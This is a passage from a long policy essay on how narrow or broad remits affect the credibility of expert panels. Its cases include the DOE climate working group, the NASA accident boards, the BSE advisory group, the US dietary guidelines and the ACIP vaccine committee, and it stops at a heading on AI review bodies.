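In December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken the law, and Young ordered the release of the records, as Clark (2025) reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the violations were established. He also found that disclosure had remedied the plaintiffs' injury, a lack of information, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The Energy Department said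 it was pleased that it could keep the report online and continue using it.

The Act governs how officials set up and run a committee, so breaking it doesn't make a group's conclusions about the climate wrong. Courts can still forbid the use of a committee's work. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred the government from relying on a report about the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the scientists who wrote it had worked in breach of the Act. Without such an order, an agency that ignores the Act risks having to hand over its e-mails after the report has already served its purpose.

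Young found "no persuasive evidence" that the EPA had violated the Act and dismissed the agency from the case. The EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group. That is hard to reconcile with the April e-mails about its deadline, unless every contact went through the Energy Department.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, less than two weeks after the judgment. EPA (2026) stated in a footnote that the agency was not relying on the group's draft or final report "for any aspect of this final action". It cited some commenters' concerns and its new view that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate in response to global climate change, so it did not need to resolve the scientific dispute. Andrew Dessler, who led the 85 researchers, thought the agency had dropped the report because it could not defend it in court. The timing is consistent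 with his explanation, though he was not a neutral observer.

### The Academies ask their own question

In August 2025, soon after the EPA published its proposal, the National Academies began a study of the same subject that no agency had requested, and paid for it from their own funds. This self-referral was consistent with their principle that their work should have a sponsor or another decision-maker who can act on it, because the EPA could act on the study even though it had not asked for it.

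Self-referral meant that no sponsoring agency could narrow the statement of task or delay its approval, but also that nobody outside the Academies had to agree that the question was fair. Critics soon raised that point. In early September, before the study was published, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into it and accused the Academies of acting as partisans against the administration. The Academies had certainly timed the study with the repeal in mind, but it would have been of little use after the decision.

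The Academies released the 135-page study on 17 September, the day of Young's first ruling and five days before the EPA stopped taking comments. The committee concluded that the evidence linking greenhouse gas emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, call the study the most powerful scientific critique the agency received, and report that environmentalists had warned the EPA it could lose in court if it failed to address such findings.

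The EPA did not dispute the Academies' answer in its final rule. It replied that the repeal was a matter of statutory interpretation and "not scientific analysis within the NAS's [National Academy of Sciences'] purview". In July the agency had asked partly whether the science still supported the finding, and five chosen experts had helped it argue that the science no longer did. By February it had narrowed the question to what the Clean Air Act allowed, on which neither panel had any standing.

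The study probably helped lead the EPA to drop the scientific argument from the rule, although its influence can't be separated from that of the lawsuit and the thousands of other comments. The EPA still repealed the finding. In March 2026, 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties asked a federal appeals court to review the repeal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. If the court rejects both the EPA's reading of the Act and its fallback argument that the vehicle rules affect the climate too little to be worth keeping, the agency will have to return to the scientific question that the Academies answered.

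## What narrow and broad remits do to a panel's credibility

The National Academies avoid value judgements, and Yoshua Bengio refuses to make recommendations. Both practices reflect a common belief that a panel stays credible by keeping to what it can establish. Others believe nearly the opposite, that people trust a panel only if it can investigate anything, because limits on its questions suggest that someone has something to hide.

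One argument for a narrow remit is that a report with fewer findings is less likely to contain a mistake, and opponents need only one mistake to attack the whole report. If each finding independently has a 98% chance of surviving scrutiny, a report with 10 findings has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes, and a report with 50 has a 36% chance. In January 2010, the IPCC had to withdraw a statement that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The mistake took up a few lines of a very long volume and did not affect the IPCC's main conclusions, but critics used it against all of them.

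The case for a broad remit depends on what readers infer from an omission. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a commissioning body is hiding a serious problem. Suppose also that a body with something to hide would narrow the remit 80% of the time, while an honest one would do so 30% of the time, to save money. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. Once the reader sees a narrow remit, the chance that the body is hiding something becomes

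(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

or 40%. The reader's suspicion doubles, although most of the bodies that narrow a remit are honest. It would not rise at all if the commissioning body had no choice, for instance because a law set the same questions for every case.

Both arguments can be right, since the first is about mistakes in what a panel covers and the second is about what it leaves out. Logic alone can't determine which effect is larger.

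### Experiments on advocacy

Researchers have tested one part of the case for narrow remits, the idea that scientists lose trust when they recommend policies. John Kotcher had seen this worry firsthand during four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In the summer of 2014, he and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment that a co-author describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy.

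Wilson's credibility suffered after only one of the six posts, in which he called for more nuclear power plants, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, ScienceBlog's 2017 report on the results of Kotcher and colleagues. His credibility did not measurably fall when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is just as prescriptive. Trust in climate scientists in general was about the same whichever post people had read. Which policy Wilson recommended therefore seems to have mattered more than whether he recommended one.

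The study could have missed small effects. With about 200 people reading each post, a comparison between two posts has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Also, nobody in the experiment attacked Wilson for his views, whereas a real panel's opponents would.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who also backed a controversial or an uncontroversial solution. Backing a solution raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Party politics seems to be more damaging. In a later set of online experiments, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated fictional academics with various political leanings. They found the neutral academics most credible, and trusted the others less the more strongly partisan their posts were.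 A charter that forbids recommendations would not protect a panel from this distrust, which comes from its members' political leanings.

### An experiment on public inquiries

In *If They Get It Right* (2006), Sulitzeanu-Kenan studied a situation closer to a panel's. In July 2004 he recruited 474 UK citizens for two web experiments. Everyone read a news story about a regulatory failure over a fictional arthritis drug. In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. This made no measurable difference to how responsible they thought the minister was.

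In the second experiment, participants also read a verdict on the health department. One version cleared the department, saying the approval had been reasonable at the time. The other criticised it for approving the drug too early and withdrawing it too late. Some participants read that the verdict came from the judge's inquiry, and others read the same words in a politician's speech. All participants then rated how biased the verdict was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed the ratings to measure credibility on a ten-point scale.

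| Source of the verdict | Clears the department | Criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 (the minister) | 3.77 (the opposition leader) |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

Participants found the judge much more credible than a politician when criticising the department, but hardly any more credible when clearing it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility".

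The fictional judge could look into "all aspects of the affair". Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose this very broad remit so that arguments about scope would not affect the results. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a narrower remit would have had, but it does suggest that a broad remit is not enough to make people believe a report that clears the government.

The Nerpo story made the department look bad, and participants rated the critical verdict as more accurate whoever delivered it. They may have thought the judge was biased simply because they thought the verdict was wrong. Only 399 participants passed a check that they had read the story, but the analysis used a weighted sample that counted as 522 people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Sulitzeanu-Kenan reports that the significant effects also appeared without the weights.

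He found a similar pattern in a real inquiry. In July 2003 the British government appointed a judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a weapons expert caught up in a dispute over the government's case for war in Iraq. Lawyers and politicians praised the way Hutton ran the hearings. When his report largely cleared the government in January 2004, many of them ridiculed it, and much of the argument was about how he had interpreted his terms of reference. Those terms had been public for six months, so some critics of the remit were probably objecting to the report's conclusions. But they had a point, because Hutton had decided that the reliability of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was outside his remit.

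These experiments tested advocacy, partisanship, and the source and content of a verdict, but none varied a panel's remit. A small change to the Nerpo study would test the remit's effect directly. Half the participants would read that the judge could examine everything, and the other half that the judge could examine only whether officials had followed the approval rules. Everyone would then read the same verdict. If a broad remit protects credibility, people should find the judge who clears the department more believable when the remit was broad.

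### The Columbia investigation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. About 90 minutes later, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an outside board under a plan NASA had written after losing Challenger in 1986. Most of the first members were on the board because of other government posts they held, such as chief of safety for the US Air Force. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, became chair. The original charter, described in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), set a reasonable task. The board had to find the facts and the actual or probable causes, and recommend how to prevent a similar accident.

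The board's working arrangements caused more trouble. The charter required the board to use NASA's standard accident investigation procedures, and NASA supplied the board's administrators and lawyer. SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003) reproduces a version of the charter in which the board also had support from the Office of Space Flight, the part of NASA responsible for the shuttle.

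On 6 February, Democrats on the House Science Committee asked President Bush to have the charter rewritten to give the board broader membership, a wider mandate and more independence. NASA revised it that day. Bart Gordon, one of the Democrats, called the changes a step in the right direction but wrote that they would not give the board's reports the "full confidence" of Congress and the public, according to SpaceNews (2003). Sherwood Boehlert, a senior Republican, also complained that the wording did not guarantee independence. *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003) reported that a further amendment removed every reference to NASA oversight or review, along with the schedule for finishing the work.

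The board itself also sought its own staff, budget and records, the power for its chair to appoint more members, and the right to publish minority reports. O'Keefe signed a charter based on these principles on 18 February. He waived the requirement to follow NASA's procedures and let the board pursue "whatever avenue you deem appropriate". Most of these changes concerned how the board would investigate, and only the freedom to pursue any avenue clearly widened the question it was investigating.

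The board then investigated much more than the cause of one accident. One of its four working groups studied how history, budgets and culture had affected the shuttle programme. The board wrote in its executive summary that it had broadened its mandate at the outset because it suspected that the accident had roots in NASA's history and culture. According to an appendix, it did so at the request of the congressional committees that oversee NASA. Both accounts may be true, since Spaceflight Now quotes a passage in which the board acknowledged that members of Congress had influenced it.

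The physical cause of the Columbia accident was a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The board concluded that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

These two findings rest on different kinds of evidence. Some NASA managers doubted that light foam could break a wing panel until investigators fired a piece at one in July 2003 and made a hole about 40 centimetres across. No such experiment could show that an organization's culture causes accidents. The board consulted specialists in organizational theory and looked at other dangerous operations, such as nuclear submarines, but readers still had to trust its judgement. It also promised witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak frankly about NASA. The broader inquiry may therefore have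 learned more than a narrow one, but outsiders could check less of what it found.

Most readers seem to have accepted both findings. NASA's acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the journalist Graham Warwick reported that O'Keefe had promised before the work began that there would be "no competing opinions". NASA also accepted the recommendations more easily than it carried them out. In 2005 an independent task group judged that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight.

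### The Challenger investigation

According to SpaceRef's *Science Democrats Seek Comprehensive and Clearly Independent Accident Review Board* (2003), the Democrats wanted a charter like that of the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed a week after the Challenger accident. Reagan's order gave the commission 120 days to establish the probable cause or causes and recommend corrective action.

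The commission found that a seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. It also found that the decision to launch was flawed, because managers had overruled or never heard the engineers' warnings. So a remit limited to the causes of one accident still led to criticism of NASA's management. The commission interpreted its mandate broadly enough to recommend safety improvements unrelated to the accident. But it wrote that the mandate did not include a detailed investigation of the whole shuttle programme or a review of the budget, both of which the Columbia board examined.

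The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, looked beyond the accident and asked how often shuttles would fail. Working engineers told him about 1 flight in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. His answer appeared as a personal appendix to the report. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A remit limited to the cause of one accident can easily leave out the likelihood of another.

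The Columbia board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional failures behind Challenger. A broader inquiry in 1986 might not have prevented the second accident, because NASA might have ignored its recommendations too. But the Rogers Commission shows that Congress could regard a panel as a model of independence even though the panel had left out a large part of the subject.

### The Southwood Working Party

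In 1988 the British government asked four scientists to advise on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease then spreading among cattle. Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the group. They had a very broad remit, which was to advise on the implications of BSE "and matters relevant thereto", as quoted in *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

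Their report, published in February 1989, said that the risk to people appeared remote and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. The scientists had seen no human cases, but related diseases take so long to appear in humans that it was far too early to expect any, and the report cautioned that complete reassurance might have to wait a decade or more.

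Ministers told the Commons in March that the risk was "very remote" and described some of their further measures as "a matter of extreme prudence" (Hansard, 1989). They had added "very", but this changed little, since the scientists had written "most unlikely". The bigger problem was that ministers and officials cited the report for years as if the assessment were settled. It remained the basis for government policy until March 1996, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). That month the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. More than 170 people in Britain have since died of the human form of the disease.

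A public inquiry under another judge, Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. People felt betrayed when the news changed. Phillips also found that Southwood's warning had been lost from sight, and that officials had not examined the reasoning behind the report closely enough. One weak point was visible at the time. The scientists wanted manufacturers to keep certain cattle offal out of baby food, but did not explain why adults could go on eating it. (The government banned this offal from all human food later in 1989.)

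The Phillips Inquiry's lessons for advisory committees were mainly about reasoning and openness, and a broader remit would not have put any of them into practice. A committee should publish its advice and its reasons, state which principles for managing risk it is applying, and not soften its assessment for fear of alarming the public. Phillips wrote that trust depends on openness, and that openness requires admitting uncertainty. Departments should also keep enough expertise to evaluate what the committee tells them.

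Southwood may have worked under an unwritten limit. He told the inquiry that the agriculture ministry's top official, Sir Derek Andrews, had hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews replied that no record supported this. Even if Southwood remembered correctly, his group still recommended destroying sick cattle, which led the government to pay farmers compensation. In his later account, *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood blamed the ministry for secrecy and for interpreting scientific advice too optimistically. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but Phillips's findings partly support it.

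The remit also gave no date for revisiting the answer. On Southwood's advice, the government created a committee under David Tyrrell, but ministers told Parliament that its job was to advise on research into BSE and related diseases. They did not list reassessing the risk to humans among its tasks. A standing committee with a wider remit followed in 1990.

### What else differed between the panels

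The table compares these three panels with Lord Oxburgh's panel on the Climatic Research Unit.

| Panel | Remit | Members and time | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 1986 | Causes of one accident, and corrective action | 13 members; four months | Criticised NASA |
| Southwood, 1988–89 | All the implications of BSE | 4 members; about eight months | Reassured the government |
| Columbia, 2003 | Causes of one accident, later the whole shuttle programme | 13 members and over 120 staff; nearly seven months | Criticised NASA |
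| Oxburgh, 2010 | Whether the unit's conclusions were honest and justified | 7 members; about one month | Cleared the unit's researchers of malpractice |

The two space panels ended up with the better reputations, and both criticised the agency they had investigated. That criticism alone would probably have led participants in the Nerpo experiment to believe them. The Columbia panel had a large staff, a separate budget and the power to run tests, as well as a broad remit. The Southwood panel's remit was even broader on paper, but it had far fewer resources.

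Differences in resources could explain the whole apparent benefit of a broad remit. Suppose people believe 70% of well-resourced panels and 30% of poorly resourced ones, whatever their remits. If 80% of broad panels are well resourced but only 20% of narrow ones are, people will believe 62% of the broad panels and 38% of the narrow ones. A historian could easily credit the remit for that gap, even though the remit has no effect in this example.

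Drawing cases from famous failures can also make narrow remits look worse than they are. If a government sets up 90 narrow panels and 10 broad ones, and a tenth of each kind fail, a book about the failures will contain nine narrow panels and one broad one. By contrast, the FAO/WHO meeting on pesticide residues answers narrow questions about many chemicals, and most of its answers never make the news. This selection also makes it hard to draw lessons about remits from the Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025). It found that recent British inquiries, such as those into infected blood and the Post Office scandal, followed several investigations that had failed to uncover the underlying problems. Narrow remits may have contributed to those failures, but so may weak powers or uncooperative officials.

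The Challenger and Columbia panels make the fairest comparison, because they had the same number of members, investigated the same type of accident at NASA, and both criticised the agency. The Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, had the narrower remit and was still believed. One pair of cases can't settle the matter, but it suggests that independence and the means to investigate mattered more to credibility than a broad remit.

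### When each claim holds

A narrow remit is most likely to protect a panel's credibility when readers accept that the panel is answering the right question. Food regulators who need to know whether residues in food are safe have little reason to distrust a panel that answers only that. It also helps to set the question before anyone knows whom the answer will embarrass. A narrow remit fails to protect credibility when people distrust the commissioning body and their suspicions are about the question it left out, as happened to the Oxburgh panel.

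A broad remit works best when the panel can investigate everything it covers and is willing to say when it can't. The WHO's joint study of the origins of COVID-19 rated the laboratory theory without being able to investigate it properly or saying that it couldn't. Including a question the panel can't investigate is worse than openly excluding it, because the panel appears to have checked. A broad inquiry also takes longer and costs more, though the public may not mind much. In a survey described in Crest Advisory's *Inquiries Perspective*, people were much less likely to give high priority to speed and low cost than to getting the evidence and staying independent of government. However, they were not weighing these priorities against a decision that couldn't wait.

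The remit probably matters most when a panel clears the organization that set it up. People believe critical findings more readily, and few ask whether the questions behind them were too narrow. An AI company that commissions a safety review of its own model and hopes for a good result therefore has an especially strong reason to let the reviewers ask unwelcome questions. However, the Nerpo experiment suggests that even the broadest remit may not convince sceptics.

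The Columbia board got some of the benefits of both narrow and broad remits by sorting its findings into three groups: the physical failures that destroyed the shuttle, the weaknesses in NASA's organization and history, and other observations that might be unrelated to the accident. A reader who rejected the board's view of NASA's culture could still accept its evidence about the foam.

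## How political pressure responds to the remit

NASA widened the Columbia board's remit after members of Congress complained about it. Other commissioning bodies change remits for less public reasons. Some exclude their own conduct to avoid blame. Some choose a broad remit to gain time, because nobody expects a quick answer to a long list of questions. A government facing two opposing camps may add the questions each side cares about and hope that a trusted panel will settle the dispute. A government that wants to keep a decision for itself can ask for evidence and forbid recommendations.

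Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart, but whatever the motive, a new remit tends to move the pressure somewhere else.

### When ministers appoint inquiries

British ministers decide whether to hold a public inquiry, write its terms of reference, set its resources and appoint its chair. They also receive the report and choose whether to accept its recommendations, as The Political Quarterly points out. A minister who expects criticism can therefore limit it at several stages, starting with the decision whether to hold an inquiry.

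Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, studied that first choice, whether to appoint an inquiry, with British data from 1984 to 2003. Only 6.6% of the issues led to an inquiry, so he borrowed a method from epidemiology and compared those issues with a random sample of the 620 that did not. He measured newspaper coverage, and coders rated how close the blame came to the government, counting blame on private companies and local councils as remote. Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision.

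The study excluded commissions that advise on policy, and it examined whether ministers appointed an inquiry, not what they asked it to investigate. Applying its findings to remits is therefore an extrapolation, but it seems a fair one, because the minister who weighs the blame when deciding whether to appoint an inquiry usually also writes its terms of reference.

A public inquiry doesn't seem to make press coverage of a scandal fade faster, so ministers may gain less from appointing one than critics assume. Critics often accuse them of using inquiries to kick scandals "into the long grass", where the public will forget them. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) tracked press coverage of 40 events, 18 of which led to a public inquiry. Coverage faded at about the same rate with an inquiry as without. A sample of 40 could easily miss a modest effect, and article counts don't capture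 a minister's other gains, such as an excuse for not answering questions in Parliament.

### Sustainability, alcohol and the US dietary guidelines

The US Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services publish the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* every five years. The guidelines affect school lunches and other federal food programmes. A committee of outside experts reviews the science before the departments write the guidelines.

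In early 2015 the committee concluded that a plant-based diet was better for people and the planet, and recommended that the government take sustainability into account (Fortune, 2015). In October the two secretaries, Tom Vilsack and Sylvia Burwell, refused. They wrote in USDA's *2015 Dietary Guidelines* (2015) that this was "a matter of scope", because a 1990 law gave them a mandate to provide "nutritional and dietary information and guidelines". They published this one day before a congressional hearing on the guidelines (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015), where they also ruled out tax policy (Perishable News, *USDA And HHS Will Keep Sustainability Out Of Dietary Guidelines*).

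The meat industry's trade association welcomed the decision, saying in a statement carried by National Hog Farmer that sustainability was outside the committee's scope and expertise and should be left to specialists. The association had an obvious commercial interest, but its point about expertise was reasonable, since most of the committee's members worked on nutrition and health. The economist Jeffrey Sachs called the decision a "shameful abnegation of political responsibility" in PR Newswire's *Fighting for Sustainability Language in Dietary Guidelines* (2015). The secretaries' reading of the law was defensible, but it was not the only possible one. Earlier editions had included advice on exercise and food safety, which are not strictly nutritional information either.

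In December 2014, before the committee had reported, Congress attached a statement to a spending law directing the agriculture secretary to leave "extraneous factors" out of the guidelines. A year later Congress made the limit binding. It barred the departments from releasing the new edition unless the revisions kept to nutritional and dietary information and reflected "significant scientific agreement". It also set aside $1 million for the National Academies to review how the departments chose the committee and wrote the guidelines, so the dispute now covered membership and procedure as well as scope.

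For the next edition, the departments published a list of topics in 2018, invited public comments and only then appointed the committee. The 2015 committee had largely chosen its own topics. There was a good case for the change, since the public could object to a missing question before the work began, and the National Academies' review had recommended a standing group to plan and rank topics. It also meant that the experts could no longer raise a subject the departments had not expected, such as sustainability.

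A panel's answers can still surprise the departments that wrote its remit. The 2020 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee advised men who drink to have no more than one drink a day, instead of two, and proposed a lower limit on added sugar. The Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services rejected both changes.

The departments then removed alcohol from the 2025 committee's remit. Instead, Congress paid for a National Academies review, and the health department commissioned a study through a federal committee on underage drinking. In December 2024 the National Academies concluded, with moderate certainty, that moderate drinkers had a lower death rate from all causes than people who never drink, and that women who drank moderately had a higher risk of breast cancer. A month later the health department's draft study put the lifetime risk of dying from alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for people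 who have more than seven drinks a week, and at 1 in 100 for those who have more than nine.

The two groups had asked different questions. One compared the death rates of drinkers and abstainers, who may also differ in income and health. The other estimated how many deaths alcohol itself causes. Alcohol producers and many members of Congress attacked the second study, arguing in part that nobody had authorised it to inform the guidelines. Splitting off the question had given the study's opponents a new argument about scope.

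The guidelines published in January 2026 dropped the daily limits on alcohol and advised people to drink less. They also recommended more protein, including from meat and full-fat dairy, although the 2025 committee had wanted more emphasis on beans, peas and lentils. The departments rejected much of the committee's report and relied on reviews by scientists they had picked. They complained, among other things, that the committee had examined the evidence through a "health equity lens", which the same departments had told it to do under the previous administration. A committee that follows its remit can still have its advice rejected if the government changes.

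### The dismissal of David Nutt

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the British government's statutory panel on illegal drugs, has an unusually broad remit. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires it to advise on measures it thinks ministers should take, including changes to the law. It may give this advice whether or not a minister has asked for it.

One of the main tasks of the UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs is to advise which class a drug belongs in. Class A carries the heaviest criminal penalties and class C the lightest. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, but the government moved it up to B. In February 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy down from A to B, and the government refused.

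The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, had just published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him in Parliament. That July, Nutt gave a lecture arguing that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and accusing Smith of distorting and devaluing scientific research. The lecture was published in October, and Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him the next day.

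In his letter to Nutt, Johnson wrote, "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy." He later argued in a letter to the *Guardian* that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Ministers answer to voters for drug laws, and they may reasonably weigh things the council doesn't, such as the signal a lower drug classification might send to teenagers. Nutt replied that he had given an academic lecture about his own field, and that ministers wanted evidence only when it suited them. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

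Johnson's distinction between advice and policy does not fit this council well, because Parliament had told it to advise on policy. He objected to the chair publicly criticising a decision after ministers had made it. No one had claimed that scientists could not discuss the harms of alcohol. The law specified what the council could advise on but not what its chair could say after a decision, and the two sides made different assumptions about that.

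The government published principles in March 2010 to fill this gap. Advisers may publish and discuss their research, but should make clear the capacity in which they speak. They should respect the government's right to decide on wider grounds than science. Ministers should not prejudge advice, and should explain publicly why they reject it. Neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust". The first principle would have protected Nutt's lecture, but Johnson could have cited the last one against Nutt's remarks about Smith in it.

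After his removal, Nutt set up an independent drugs committee with private money, and in November 2010 he and two colleagues published a ranking of 20 drugs in the *Lancet* that put alcohol as the most harmful overall, ahead of heroin. The next year Parliament left the official council's remit as broad as before but dropped a requirement that its members include people from particular professions, among them medicine, pharmacy and chemistry. The government wanted more flexibility in choosing experts, while critics feared that ministers could now appoint fewer scientists.

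### The vote on the UN panel's members

The General Assembly adopted the final charter of the UN's scientific panel on AI without a vote. Its next formal decision was on appointing the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments.

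The United States objected mainly to the panel's remit. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organization to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, so the margin shows how isolated the objection was but overstates active support for the panel.

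Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain replied more directly to the complaint about sovereignty, arguing that no state could build the necessary frameworks alone. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that Canada, South Korea, Australia and other US allies joined.

Ukraine joined that statement too, but abstained. It objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. The vote was on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39.

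The drafters had confined the panel to non-military matters and existing research and had forbidden it to prescribe policy, but these limits did not win American support. A narrower text might not have helped, because the United States objected to the UN taking up AI at all. A month earlier, it had announced its withdrawal from dozens of international bodies, including the IPCC, so its vote may reflect its view of the UN more than its view of this charter.

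Some supporters also used the meeting to influence the work. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building in developing countries as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those rules. Neither request changed the remit's wording, but either could affect which questions get the most attention. The United States could instead withhold money, since the members' travel depends on voluntary contributions.

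### Members, money, meetings and publication

The cases so far are all public disputes, so they show where opponents apply pressure when a settled remit doesn't end an argument, but not how often it does. One US committee came under pressure at nearly all of these points within a year.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Most private health plans must cover a vaccine once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts the committee's recommendation. The committee also sets the list of vaccines that a federal programme provides free to eligible children. Because its decisions have direct consequences, there is more to gain from controlling it than from controlling a panel whose report ministers can ignore.

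In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee. He called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines without a vote by the new committee. The government later argued in court that Kennedy could act without the committee because it was "purely advisory".

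On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and set aside the votes taken under Kennedy. He found that Kennedy had not complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which the Climate Working Group also broke. Kennedy signed a new charter fifteen days later. The table compares the previous version, CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, with the new one, CDC's *Charter Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, filed on 1 April.

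| Clause | Previous charter | April 2026 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Use of vaccines to control disease, with safety among the factors | Adds gaps in safety research, the cumulative effects of vaccines, and other countries' schedules |
| Self-referral | May write guidance on unlicensed vaccines "if circumstances warrant" | Only if the CDC director also directs it to |
| Expertise | Immunization and public health, or the use, study or assessment of vaccines | Adds other fields, including toxicology, data science and "recovery from serious vaccine injuries" |
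| Meetings | About three a year | At the discretion of a federal officer, who consults the chair |
| Publication | Adopted recommendations "are published" in the CDC's weekly journal | They "may be published" there |
| Estimated yearly cost, with staff | About $2.2 million | About $1.2 million |

In AP's *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026), a health department spokesman said that the renewal was routine and signalled no wider shift in policy. The renewal was due, but that doesn't explain the new wording. Aaron Siri, a lawyer for a group critical of vaccines, had sent Kennedy proposals for the charter, and some of them appear to be in it, according to Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026). Such a match is weak evidence of influence by itself, as with the lobbyists' requests during the UN negotiation.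 Siri's contact was much more direct, though, because he wrote to Kennedy, who would sign the charter.

Looking for gaps in safety research is ordinary scientific work, and the April charter still required the committee to consider benefits as well as risks. The problem is that the committee had more questions and a budget about 44% smaller, so it could list gaps much more easily than it could help close them. Medical societies later warned, in PIDS's *New ACIP Charter Will Delay Vaccine Access* (2026), that the emphasis on gaps could become a reason to delay or withdraw recommendations.

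The April charter lapsed because the CDC had missed a deadline for public notice under the rules revised in December 2025, and the agency had to re-establish the committee in May (Federal Register, 2026). The replacement charter no longer singled out mRNA vaccines or listed the new specialisms, according to *(Another) New ACIP Charter, More HHS Reshuffling, and a Major New Outbreak* (Brandstetter Figueroa, Mulholland and Steier, 2026). It called instead for "a balanced range of scientific, clinical, and public health expertise", and still let Kennedy choose the members.

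That phrase sounds like the Act's requirement of balance. In CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, Jake Scott, an infectious-disease physician at Stanford, said the phrase was loose enough to admit almost anyone with a job related to health. The health department said the charter made the committee's role clearer and preserved its mission. Both could be right, since the effect of a vague clause depends mostly on who makes the appointments.

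By early October the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government asked an appeals court to lift the block on the appointees so that Kennedy could reconstitute the committee. One of the appeals judges complained that Murphy had not explained why he had the authority to block the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The medical groups that had sued wanted the block to remain. Their win on membership had so far left the committee unable to answer any question.

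A new mRNA flu vaccine shows how the freeze on the vaccine committee affects insurance coverage. Regulators approved the vaccine in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers don't have to cover it without the committee's recommendation. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for it anyway, because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the law without making coverage depend on the committee.

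## What today's AI review bodies are asked, and what they are not

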